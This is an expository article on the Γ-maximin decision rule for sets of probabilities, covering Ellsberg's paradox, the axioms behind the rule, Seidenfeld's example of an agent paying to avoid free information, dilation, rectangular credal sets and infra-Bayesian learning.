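# The Γ-maximin decision rule and its inconsistency over time

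## How the rule ranks options, and which axiom it breaks

Γ-maximin (read "gamma-maximin") is a rule for choosing among options when an agent's beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The rule rates each option by its lowest expected utility under any probability function in the set, then picks the option with the highest rating. It has roots in statistics, where it guards against reliance on one doubtful prior distribution. Economists call it maxmin expected utility and use it to model people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Some of its critics accept sets of probabilities and reject only the rule, because an agent that follows it can rank the same plans differently at different times.

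Γ-maximin modifies expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. A ticket with a utility of 1 if a horse wins and 0 if it loses has an expected utility of 0.3 for an agent who gives the horse a 30% chance of winning. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it had exactly one probability function and maximized expected utility with it.

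### Beliefs as a set of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term credal set for a set of probability functions that represents an agent's beliefs. An agent unsure about an event E might have a credal set, Γ, in which the probability of E ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Authors usually take Γ to be closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members).

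One reason to use a set of probabilities is that it can show how much evidence supports an estimate. Suppose an agent has seen one coin land heads about fifty times in a hundred tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. A single probability function will typically give heads a probability of one half for both coins, based on data for the first and only on symmetry for the second. A credal set can distinguish them by assigning exactly 0.5 to heads on the tested coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 to heads on the other. Defenders of single probabilities reply that their model also reflects the difference, since one more toss would change the estimate for the untested coin much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) accepts this but points out that it cannot justify preferring to bet on the tested coin now, because the two bets still have the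 same expected utility.

In a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi argues that an agent can be clear about its own state of mind and still decline to settle on a single probability, because it may have judged that the evidence does not support one. Levi also thought that an individual can be in conflict in the way a committee is, with several probability functions and no good way to average them.

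Daniel Ellsberg gave the example that did most to bring such sets into decision theory. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent first chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, and then between $100 if the ball is not black and $100 if it is not red. Many people choose red first and then "not red". No single probability function fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring "not red" to "not black" implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red.

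Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people who choose this way have no wish to conform to Savage's axioms, including Savage himself when Ellsberg tried such bets on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pattern as robust among many experimental subjects but cites later experiments in which it was rarer than usually supposed. It also reports a deflationary explanation by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that subjects may be suspicious of the urn bets because, in ordinary life, someone who offers a bet may know more than the person taking it.

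Γ-maximin produces Ellsberg's pattern. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0. Every function in the credal set gives red a probability of 1/3, black some value λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remainder. The bet on red therefore always has an expected utility of 1/3, while the bet on black has an expected utility of λ, which can be as low as 0. The bet on "not red" always has an expected utility of 2/3, while the bet on "not black" has 1 − λ, which can be as low as 1/3. The rule compares these minimums, so it ranks red above black and "not red" above "not black". The agent values the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and the bet on "not black" as if it held no yellow ones, so no fixed pessimistic belief could replace the rule.

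### The formula and its axioms

In symbols, the agent chooses the option a that maximizes

min over P in Γ of E_P[u(a)],

where u(a) is the utility that a yields in each state and E_P is the expectation under P. The minimum is the option's lower expectation. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the choice as a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution in Γ that hurts the agent most. If Γ has one member, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If Γ contains every probability function, the rule looks only at the worst outcome of each option, which is the older maximin rule.

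Statisticians usually write the rule in terms of losses and call it Γ-minimax. It selects the procedure whose greatest expected loss over Γ is smallest. Abraham Wald recommended minimax in 1950 for problems where the experimenter has no prior distribution. A year later, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the best and worst expected payoffs over a set of distributions, which gives Γ-maximin when all the weight is on the worst.

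The rule lacked an account of the preferences it commits an agent to until Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) supplied one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published in 1989. Their options, which they call acts, assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, so two acts can be mixed. An equal mixture of f and g is the act that gives, in every state, an even chance of f's prize or g's prize. They state six axioms.

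Four of the axioms are standard. Ordering requires preferences to rank all acts completely and transitively. Continuity requires that if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse. Under monotonicity, an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Non-degeneracy requires that the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

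The other two axioms, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, matter most. Expected utility needs the Independence axiom, on which mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Certainty-independence is weaker because it requires this only when the third act is constant, giving the same lottery in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the weaker axiom on the grounds that an agent can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily, and so is less likely to reverse its ranking, and that full Independence ignores hedging, since a third act may do well exactly where one of the first two does badly. Uncertainty aversion rules out a dislike of hedging, so an agent that is indifferent between f and g likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

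By the theorem, preferences satisfy the five axioms other than non-degeneracy if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set of probabilities such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The zero and unit of u can be chosen freely. With non-degeneracy added, the set is unique. The proof turns preferences into a function that assigns a value to each pattern of utilities across the states. Certainty-independence ensures that adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive factor, changes the function's value in the same way. Uncertainty aversion ensures that the value of a sum of patterns is at least the sum of their values. For any such function, a separating-hyperplane argument shows that each act has a probability function under which its expected utility equals its value and every other act's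 expected utility is at least as high as that act's value. The credal set is built from these probability functions.

The result is an equivalence. It does not establish that reason requires the axioms, or that an agent who obeys them has the set in mind. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings. The set may be the agent's own beliefs, or it may be the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms support Wald's criterion. The economist Klaus Nehring (2016) uses this theorem as an example in arguing that the motives behind behaviour cannot be formally inferred from purely behavioural data. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent that values the bet on black at 0.2 may regard 0.2 as the lowest probability worth considering, or may think anything from 0 to 2/3 possible and mind the uncertainty only moderately, but the theorem assigns it the same set either way.

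The rule can also be axiomatized without built-in lotteries, as Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later did in Savage's framework.

### Seidenfeld's four options

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld devised a simple numerical example of the problem that weakening the axiom causes. The probability of E can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Option A pays 1 if E occurs, B pays 1 if it does not, and C pays 0.4 for certain. Under option D, the agent gets A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. Under every probability function in Γ, heads has probability 0.5 and the coin toss is independent of E.

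| Option | Utility if E | Utility if not E | Expected utility when P(E) = p | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | p | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among the first three options alone, Γ-maximin picks C. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it maximizes expected utility for at least one probability in Γ. It forbids only C, because either A or B is worth at least 0.5 whatever p is. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, uses these three options to separate the two rules. The two rules also disagree in a coin problem that Troffaes works through, with six options and a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.7. Γ-maximin selects a sure 2.35, although under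 each of those probabilities some other option is worth 2.4 or more.

Γ-maximin's choice of C is defensible when the only alternatives are A and B, because the agent does not know which of those two is better and a wrong guess may leave it with an option worth 0.25. This defense fails once D is available. D is worth 0.5 under every probability, so Γ-maximin itself ranks D above C.

But D is an even mixture of A and B, each of which the rule rates at 0.25. Since the agent is indifferent between A and B, independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with B. This mixing turns A into D and leaves B unchanged, yet Γ-maximin rates D at 0.5 and B at 0.25. Mixing can even reverse a strict preference. The rule prefers C to A, but half C and half B has a lower expectation of 0.325, against 0.5 for half A and half B. Both violations occur because A covers the state where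 B fails. Mixing with a constant provides no such hedge, so half A and half C has a lower expectation of 0.325, still below C's 0.4, as certainty-independence requires.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, used Ellsberg's own bets to argue in 1961 that it is a mistake to value a hedge in this way. He compared two plans that depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first takes the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "not red" if it lands tails. The second takes the bet on black for heads and the bet on "not black" for tails. Whichever ball is drawn, either plan gives an even chance of $100. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences likes the first plan's bet better on both sides of the coin, yet the two plans offer the same prospect. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, because the combined bets no longer contain the uncertainty that the agent objected to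 in the separate ones. That is true before the toss, but afterward the agent holds one of the separate bets again. An agent whose rule lacks Independence then gets into difficulty because, as Bradley notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, it will pay to avoid free information.

### Ordering or Independence

Γ-maximin gives every option a number that does not depend on what else is available. It therefore satisfies Ordering, and adding or removing other options never changes how it ranks two that remain, but it violates Independence. E-admissibility violates Ordering but satisfies Independence. This is because, under each probability in Γ, the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so mixing every option on a menu with the same extra option leaves the best ones best.

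E-admissibility violates Ordering. It permits both options when the choice is between A and C, since C does at least as well as A whenever p is 0.4 or less, and also when the choice is between B and C. But when all three are available, it rules out C. Bradley discusses the condition this violates with a restaurant menu: a diner who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should not turn down steak when all three are on offer. Permitting both A and C also cannot mean indifference between them, because if A's prize rises from 1 to 1.1, E-admissibility still permits either the improved A or C, although the improved A is plainly better than A.

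The dependence on the menu is less arbitrary than it looks. Under each probability, at least one of A and B beats C, although neither beats it under all of them. Schervish and colleagues prove that, for a closed Γ, whenever E-admissibility rejects an option, some mixture of the options it permits has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Here that mixture is D. If the menu already includes all mixtures, E-admissibility rejects exactly those options that some single rival beats throughout Γ, so pairwise comparison is enough. They also show that neither rule is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a package of individually favourable bets that together lose for certain.

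E-admissibility is also much less decisive. In Ellsberg's urn it permits all four bets, so it allows the usual pattern without recommending it.

Γ-maximin also has a smaller defect, because it ranks options only by their minimum expectation. In Ellsberg's urn, the bet on black and receiving nothing both have a lower expectation of 0, so the rule is indifferent between them. Yet the bet weakly dominates, since it is never worse than nothing and is better if the ball is black. This can happen only when some probability in Γ gives zero to every state in which the two options differ, so it cannot arise among Seidenfeld's options. Troffaes avoids the problem by discarding dominated options before applying the rule, but the repaired rule slightly violates Ordering, which Γ-maximin was supposed to satisfy. Suppose a third bet on the urn gains 2 if the ball is red, loses 1 if it is yellow and pays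 nothing if it is black. Its lower expectation is also 0, and there is no dominance between it and either of the other options. The repaired rule is indifferent between this bet and nothing, and between this bet and the bet on black, yet it strictly prefers the bet on black to nothing.

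## Why the rule can pay to avoid free information

Under Γ-maximin, option D is worth 0.5 before the coin lands and 0.25 afterward, because by then D has become either A or B. In *A Contrast Between Two Decision Rules for Use with (Convex) Sets of Probabilities* (2004), Seidenfeld used this drop to construct a sequential decision problem. The agent can keep the status quo, worth 0, buy D now for 0.40, or wait to see how the coin lands and then either buy D for 0.35 or take 0.05 instead. (The paper describes the discount as a payment for waiting and puts it at 0.5 units, but its figures require 0.05.) The agent knows all of this from the start. After seeing the coin, it conditions every probability in Γ on the result by Bayes' rule, which is called prior-by-prior updating.

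Before the toss, the agent rates the complete plans as follows:

| Plan | Expected utility when P(E) = p | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Buy D blind for 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Look, then buy D either way | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Look, then buy D only after heads | 0.5p − 0.15 | −0.025 |
| Look, then buy D only after tails | 0.35 − 0.5p | −0.025 |
| Look, then take 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.05 |

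The best plan is to look and then buy D however the coin lands, but the agent will not carry it out. After heads, D is A, which has a lower expectation of 0.25. Buying it for 0.35 is worth −0.10, so the agent takes the 0.05 instead. After tails, D is B and the arithmetic is the same.

A myopic agent, which ignores its own later changes of preference, chooses to look because it intends to buy. It then abandons the plan and ends up with 0.05. A foresighted agent predicts the switch. It knows that looking will really bring it 0.05, so it buys D blind for 0.40, which is worth 0.10. That is the better result of the two, yet "look, then buy D" would have given it the same bet for 0.05 less, and so would have left it 0.05 better off in every state of the world. (A resolute agent would simply stick to that plan.)

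The discount for waiting partly offsets the foresighted agent's aversion to the information. Suppose D costs 0.35 whether or not the agent looks, and the 0.05 is also available either way. Buying without looking is then worth 0.15 and looking is worth 0.05, so the agent would pay up to 0.10 not to see the coin, even though looking is free.

Decision theorists distinguish the extensive form of a problem, a tree of successive choices, from its normal form, a single choice among complete plans. An agent with one probability function gets the same answer from both. Under Γ-maximin, the best plan in the normal form of Seidenfeld's problem is to look and then buy, but in the extensive form, which is solved by working back from the last choice, it is to buy without looking.

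### Dilation

Before the toss, D's chance of winning is exactly 0.5 under every probability in Γ. After heads, D wins if E occurs, so its chance of winning ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. After tails, D wins if E does not occur, and the range is the same. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, use the term dilation for cases like this, where the bounds on an event's probability widen whatever is observed.

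The coin toss gives no information about E, whose probability interval stays at 0.25 to 0.75. It does give information about whether D will win, but the functions in Γ differ on which result favors D. If p is 0.7, heads makes a win more likely and tails makes it less likely, while the reverse is true if p is 0.3. *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2015) proves that dilation occurs if and only if the functions differ in this way. For each possible result, the event and the result must be negatively correlated under the functions that put the event's conditional probability near its lower bound, and positively correlated under those that put it near its upper bound.

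An agent with a single probability function has no reason to avoid the coin. Savage proved this in general, and the statistician I. J. Good made the result famous in the 1960s. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), lecture notes from a summer school on imprecise probabilities, give a short proof. The expected utility of the option that is best without looking is the average, over the possible results, of its expected utility given each result. An agent that looks can still choose that option after every result, and can switch whenever another option is better, so on average it cannot do worse.

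With D priced at 0.35 throughout, an agent certain that p is 0.5 would buy after either result, so the coin would be worth nothing to it. An agent certain that p is 0.7 would buy after heads and take the 0.05 after tails. Its average would be 0.20 instead of 0.15, so the coin would be worth 0.05. No probability in Γ gives the coin a negative value, but its value under the rule is −0.10.

The proof fails for Γ-maximin because an option's lower expectation need not be the average of its lower expectations given each result. The worst case for D is p = 0.25 after heads and p = 0.75 after tails. No function in Γ has both values of p, so D's lower expectation is higher before the toss than after either result.

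The agent will pay more to avoid information when the probability interval is wider. Pedersen and Wheeler use an event whose probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent must either accept a sure loss of $0.50 or take an even-money $1 bet, which wins if either a fair coin lands heads and the event occurs, or the coin lands tails and the event does not occur. Before the toss, the bet's expected value is 0. Afterward, its lower expectation is −$0.80 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent accepts the sure loss. The agent would therefore pay up to $0.50 to avoid learning the result of the toss before choosing.

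Dilation can also arise outside such constructed bets. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) models a clinician who chooses treatment by Γ-maximin and can use tests that widen the range for the probability of illness whatever the result. Updating on such a test never gives the clinician a higher value than disregarding it, even when the test is free, because the worst case over a wider range cannot be better. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), however, describes a class of credal sets for which an agent that applies Γ-minimax after seeing the data always values a more informative experiment at least as highly as a less informative one.

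### The general argument against dropping Independence

Seidenfeld had already made a broader argument in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) about any rule that keeps Ordering and drops Independence. Seidenfeld argues that replacing outcomes at the end of a decision tree with others that such a rule ranks as equal can change the choice it recommends at the start.

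Options A to D can illustrate the argument. Between D and C, the sure 0.4, Γ-maximin chooses D. If D gave a sure 0.25 instead of A after heads and instead of B after tails, it would be worth only 0.25 and the rule would choose C, even though Γ-maximin is indifferent to each replacement taken separately. The *Editors' Note* that accompanied the article's first replies calls the charge "sequential incoherence", which Seidenfeld held that Levi's rule, E-admissibility, avoids. E-admissibility does not treat A as equal to a sure 0.25, since A is better whenever p is above 0.25. If two outcomes have the same expected utility under every probability in Γ, exchanging them does not change the expected utility of any plan.

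Edward McClennen, a philosopher who would rather give up Independence than Ordering, objected that this begs the question. Someone who rejects Independence has no reason to grant that a larger gamble keeps its rank when one of its parts is replaced by another ranked equally. Seidenfeld answered with a separate proof of this substitution principle. *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (Rabinowicz 2000) reports the dispute that followed. Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that the proof is invalid, and Seidenfeld replied that it applies only to agents whose preferences stay stable throughout the decision. The two then disagreed about what stability requires.

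Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, holds that the critics have misidentified the central issue. On Steele's reconstruction, the argument depends on how an agent should model its own future choices between branches that it will then rank as equal, and is much more persuasive in this form.

In Seidenfeld's example, the value of passing up C depends on what the agent expects to do later. Suppose that an agent that passes up C will see the coin and may then exchange whichever bet it holds for a sure 0.25, an exchange about which it will be indifferent. If it expects to keep its bet after either result, passing up C is worth 0.5 and is the right choice. If it expects to make the exchange after even one result, passing up C is worth 0.25 and it should take C. Γ-maximin does not determine which forecast the agent should use, because the rule permits both actions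 once the coin has landed.

Breaking ties in favor of the plan it preferred at the start helps the agent only when its options are exactly tied. If the sure sum is raised to 0.26, the agent will take it after either result, so improving one of its later options by 0.01 cuts the value of passing up C from 0.5 to 0.26. The difficulty then no longer depends on the principle about substituting equals that McClennen and Rabinowicz attacked.

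### How far E-admissibility does better

In Seidenfeld's 2004 problem, whenever the agent can buy D, it can also buy D's mirror image for the same price. This bet becomes B after heads and A after tails. Adding it doesn't change what Γ-maximin chooses, because its lower expectation after the toss is also 0.25.

Under E-admissibility, Levi's rule, the agent looks at the coin and then buys. After either result, it can buy A for 0.35, buy B for 0.35 or take 0.05. This is the earlier choice among A, B and C with 0.35 taken off each, so the rule forbids taking the 0.05, just as it forbade C. It also forbids buying without looking, as a complete plan, because "look, then buy D" is worth 0.05 more under every probability. Seidenfeld takes this as a reason to blame Γ-maximin, rather than dilation, for the refusal of information. However, Levi's rule still constrains the agent rather loosely. It lets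 the agent buy D after heads and the mirror image after tails, which amounts to paying 0.35 for A.

Without the mirror image, the advantage can disappear. After heads, the agent can only buy A for 0.35 or take the 0.05. E-admissibility permits both, as it did with A and C alone, so the agent needs another test to choose between them. If it uses Γ-maximin, it will take the 0.05 after either result. An agent that foresees this will buy for 0.40 without seeing the result, as it would if it had followed Γ-maximin all along.

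Pedersen and Wheeler note that E-admissibility respects the value of free information if the agent instead breaks ties among the permitted options by maximizing expected utility under a least informative distribution. In Seidenfeld's problem the natural choice is p = 0.5, and the agent would look and then buy D for 0.35. But this comes close to abandoning sets of probabilities. If the chosen distribution belongs to Γ, E-admissibility already permits any option that maximizes expected utility under it, so the combined rule is ordinary expected utility maximization with a single probability function.

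### Whether refusing free evidence is irrational

Γ-maximin can require an agent to refuse free information, whereas E-admissibility on its own sometimes permits this but never requires it. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, base their answer on this difference. They start from two claims that look compelling, that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence and that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs. They favor decision theories that merely permit avoiding such evidence over theories that require avoiding it. By that standard, Γ-maximin does worse than E-admissibility. The standard is lenient, though, because the refusal it allows may be the same blind purchase at 0.40 that leaves the agent worse off in every state.

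Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, defends agents that follow Γ-maximin and argues that the usual calculation of the value of information to them is mistaken because it uses the same credal set to evaluate looking and not looking. By deciding to look, the agent learns something about what it will later believe. If its present beliefs have to cohere with the beliefs it expects to have, its credal set may change as soon as it decides, before it has seen anything. Hill compares this to buying insurance, where the buyer should consider the probability of damage both with and without the policy, because the two may differ.

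Agents with a single probability function also turn down free information when the decision to look affects the probabilities. In an example from SIPTA's notes, an agent can bet on either of two states and gives the first a probability of 0.75. Deciding to observe an irrelevant signal would lower that probability to 0.60, so the agent is better off betting without the signal.

Hill proves that information never has negative value for a dynamically consistent agent, in any choice, if and only if the credal set the agent would have after accepting the information lies inside the set it would have after declining. According to Hill, when this condition fails, the information has an opportunity cost because the agent gives up something else it expected to learn.

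For example, an investor in a company that is testing a drug gives a probability of 1/3 to regular performance and knows nothing about how the rest divides between good and bad. She expects to learn whether performance is regular, and then gets an offer to learn whether it is bad. If the offer adds to what she already expects, she will learn the full result, and she never has a reason to refuse. If it replaces what she expects, then in Hill's numbers her probability for regular performance widens from exactly 1/3 to a range from 2/15 to 4/5. If she then had to choose between bets on regular and good performance, each with a prize of utility 1, she would value deciding with the information at 2/15 and without it at 1/3, so she has a sensible reason to decline.

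This defense does not fit Seidenfeld's coin well, because an agent that watches the coin land gives up no other information. Hill's condition requires the set of probabilities the agent adopts on deciding to look to lie inside Γ. Dynamic consistency also requires that set to be rectangular, which here means that it contains every combination of its probabilities for E given heads and for E given tails. Those two probabilities are equal in every member of Γ, because the coin is independent of E. A rectangular set inside Γ can therefore have only one member, so the agent would have to settle on an exact probability for E merely because it had decided to watch a coin. If it does not, Hill's theorem implies that there is at least one choice it would prefer to make without looking.

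Pedersen and Wheeler question whether rational agents must always welcome free information. Their main example uses a precise probability function that is only finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities when there are finitely many events, but may not when there are infinitely many. An event E has a probability of 1/2. If E occurs, a process picks a positive integer, giving 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on. If E does not occur, the process gives every integer a probability of 0, as a fair lottery over all the positive integers would have to. Whichever integer the agent learns was picked, the agent becomes certain that E occurred.

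Suppose this agent must choose between an even-money $1 bet against E and a sure loss of $0.50. (The paper describes the bet as paying on E, but its figures are correct only for a bet against E.) Without knowing the integer, the agent values the bet at 0 and takes it. After learning the integer, whatever it is, the agent values the bet at −$1 and accepts the sure loss instead. It would therefore pay up to $0.50 to avoid the information, even though it maximizes expected utility with a single probability function.

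The standard response to this case is to change the beliefs, by requiring probabilities to add up over infinitely many events as well, while Seidenfeld's response to dilation is to change the decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler see no good reason to treat the two cases so differently, even though dilation needs only finitely many possible observations and their own example needs infinitely many. However, the cases also differ in that the stronger requirement on probabilities removes the problem for Pedersen and Wheeler's agent but cannot remove it for Seidenfeld's, because every function in his Γ already satisfies it.

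## Two ways to restore consistency: a larger probability set or a different update

In Seidenfeld's problem, the agent abandons its plan because D's worst case is worse after either result of the toss than before the toss. An agent can remove this mismatch and still follow Γ-maximin. Economists have mostly enlarged the credal set, while infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that grew out of AI alignment research, replaces prior-by-prior updating.

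### Rectangular sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified the credal sets that make the rule dynamically consistent. These sets are rectangular, meaning that they contain every combination of their own marginal probabilities for the evidence and conditional probabilities given the evidence. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) summarizes the result. Suppose every probability function in a rectangular set gives every possible observation a positive probability. If the agent will prefer one plan to another whatever it observes, it also prefers that plan beforehand. Conversely, if an agent of this kind has dynamically consistent preferences, a rectangular set can represent them.

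Seidenfeld's Γ is not rectangular, since each function in it gives E the same probability after heads as after tails. Letting the two probabilities vary separately between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the rectangular hull of Γ, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. One of the added functions combines D's worst cases after heads and after tails, so D is already worth 0.25 before the coin is tossed.

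| Plan | Lower expectation over Γ | Lower expectation over the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0 |
| Buy D blind for 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Look, then buy D either way | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Look, then buy D after only one of the results | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Look, then take 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the hull, the agent plans to look at the coin and then take the 0.05, and it still prefers the 0.05 after either result. It also no longer pays to avoid looking. If D costs 0.35 and the 0.05 is available whether or not the agent looks, looking and not looking are both worth 0.05.

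The agent with the hull gives up a better plan. Under every probability in the original set, "look, then buy D" has an expected utility of 0.15, three times what the agent accepts. Even the foresighted agent that bought D without looking could expect 0.10. The agent with the hull ends up with the same result as the myopic agent, though it planned to. It would also choose option C, the sure 0.4, over D, which is worth 0.5 under every probability it started with. Under the probability functions it has added, the coin is evidence about E, which the agent knows to be false.

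Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn first. If it were to learn about E before the coin, Γ would already be rectangular, because every function in it gives heads a probability of 0.5 whether or not E occurs, whereas the hull would not be rectangular. So the agent needs different beliefs about the same coin and event, depending on the order in which it learns about them.

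Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend the enlargement by separating the evidence from the probability set that the agent uses to choose. In their example, which resembles Seidenfeld's, an urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet pays 1 if the ball is blue or yellow, so its chance of winning is exactly one half. But the agent will first learn whether the ball is in the red and blue group or the yellow and pink group, and after either answer the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. A cautious agent will then prefer a sure 0.5 to the bet.

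On their account, the bet looks unambiguous when judged by the evidence alone, and the agent may reject that judgment. They propose two axioms. Under the first, the evidence determines preferences only in restricted cases, such as between prospects whose uncertainty the next piece of information will fully resolve. Under the second, the agent favors such a prospect over an ambiguous one unless the evidence, given some answer, supports the ambiguous one. Together with more standard conditions, these axioms imply that the agent chooses by Γ-maximin over the rectangular hull of the evidence.

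This gives the hull a rationale, but the agent can still reject a bet that is better under every probability the evidence allows. If the bet paid an extra 0.01 whatever the color, it would be worth 0.51 under each of those probabilities. The agent would still choose the sure 0.5, because the bet's lower expectation over the hull is only 0.01.

### When the opponent chooses

Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict between the two rankings to two different games against a bookie, who gains whatever the agent loses. In the first game, the bookie picks a probability function from the set, both players see the observation, and then the agent acts. In the second, the bookie picks the function after seeing the observation. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the agent's equilibrium strategy in the first game is a plan that the rule ranks best at the start. In the second game, it is an action that the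 rule ranks best after prior-by-prior updating.

In Seidenfeld's problem, a bookie who must choose p before the toss cannot hurt an agent who looks and then buys D, because that plan is worth 0.15 whatever p is. A bookie who chooses p after the toss can pick the value that is worst for D, whatever the result, so the agent is right to take the 0.05. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that each strategy is consistent in its own game. The inconsistency arises when the agent plans for one game and then plays the other.

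They grant that real agents seldom face a bookie, so the games are mainly useful for distinguishing two kinds of caution. For Seidenfeld's coin, the game in which the bookie chooses p before the toss seems the better model. The toss does not affect E, so a bookie who resets p after the coin lands does not represent any danger the agent faces.

An agent that updates prior by prior and then applies Γ-maximin can do worse than one that ignores the evidence. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, the agent must predict a quantity that equals 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise equals 0. It first observes a signal whose connection with the quantity is unknown. The best plan is to predict 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong a third of the time. But after prior-by-prior updating, the probability that the quantity equals 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent picks its prediction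 at random and expects to be wrong half the time. Rectangularity rules out such cases, though it is not always necessary. Grünwald and Halpern also describe a non-rectangular set for which every choice that is best after the observation was also best at the start.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) extends the issue to statistics. It shows that, when all the priors agree on the probabilities of the data, choosing after prior-by-prior updating is equivalent to guarding against every prior in the rectangular hull. It recommends choosing this way only if averaging the updated beliefs over the possible data gives back the original set. Its result that better information never loses value requires the same condition. Seidenfeld's coin fails this condition because averaging turns D's exact probability of 0.5 into a range from 0.25 to 0.75.

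Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study standard statistical rules that researchers choose in advance for their worst-case guarantees. They find that researchers may reasonably want to abandon many of these rules once they see the data. Their consistent alternatives require a single probability distribution over the possible data but allow a worst-case choice once the data are seen. The researcher can therefore plan by working backward, as the agent with the hull does.

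Prior-by-prior updating also ignores how well each function predicted the evidence, a weakness that a larger set does not fix. Grünwald and Halpern give an example, adapted here with round numbers. One function gives an observation a probability of 99% and, given that observation, an event a probability of 99%. Another function gives 1% for both. After the observation, the updated set puts the event's probability anywhere from 1% to 99%, even though the first function gave the observation 99 times the probability that the second did.

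### What infra-Bayesianism uses sets for

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address a problem in learning. The usual guarantees for an agent that learns by Bayes' rule assume that its hypotheses include the true environment. But *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that the real world contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents. No hypothesis the agent can compute will describe such a world exactly.

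The agent can still learn some of the world's properties. Suppose it receives a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern it can compute. A hypothesis can then be the credal set of all probability distributions under which every other bit is 0, which leaves the rest unconstrained. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend, develops most of the theory with credal sets alone.

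The agent evaluates each hypothesis by its worst case. Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, saw no compelling reason for this choice. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if other parts of the theory changed to match. He also doubted that risk aversion justified the choice, since human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning. Kosoy replied that the purpose is to guarantee a level of utility. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and one of them is true of the environment, then in the long run the agent gets at least the expected utility that this hypothesis secures. Best-case reasoning gives no similar guarantee. Shah accepted this point. This is a reason to use maximin for someone who wants a guaranteed level of utility, but it leaves open whether a rational agent must want that more than, say, a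 good average.

For some problems, an efficient algorithm can achieve the guarantee. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner that repeatedly chooses an action while an adversary chooses the distribution of the outcome, within limits that the true hypothesis sets for each action and the learner has to discover. For one class of linear problems, they give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total shortfall from the guaranteed level grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

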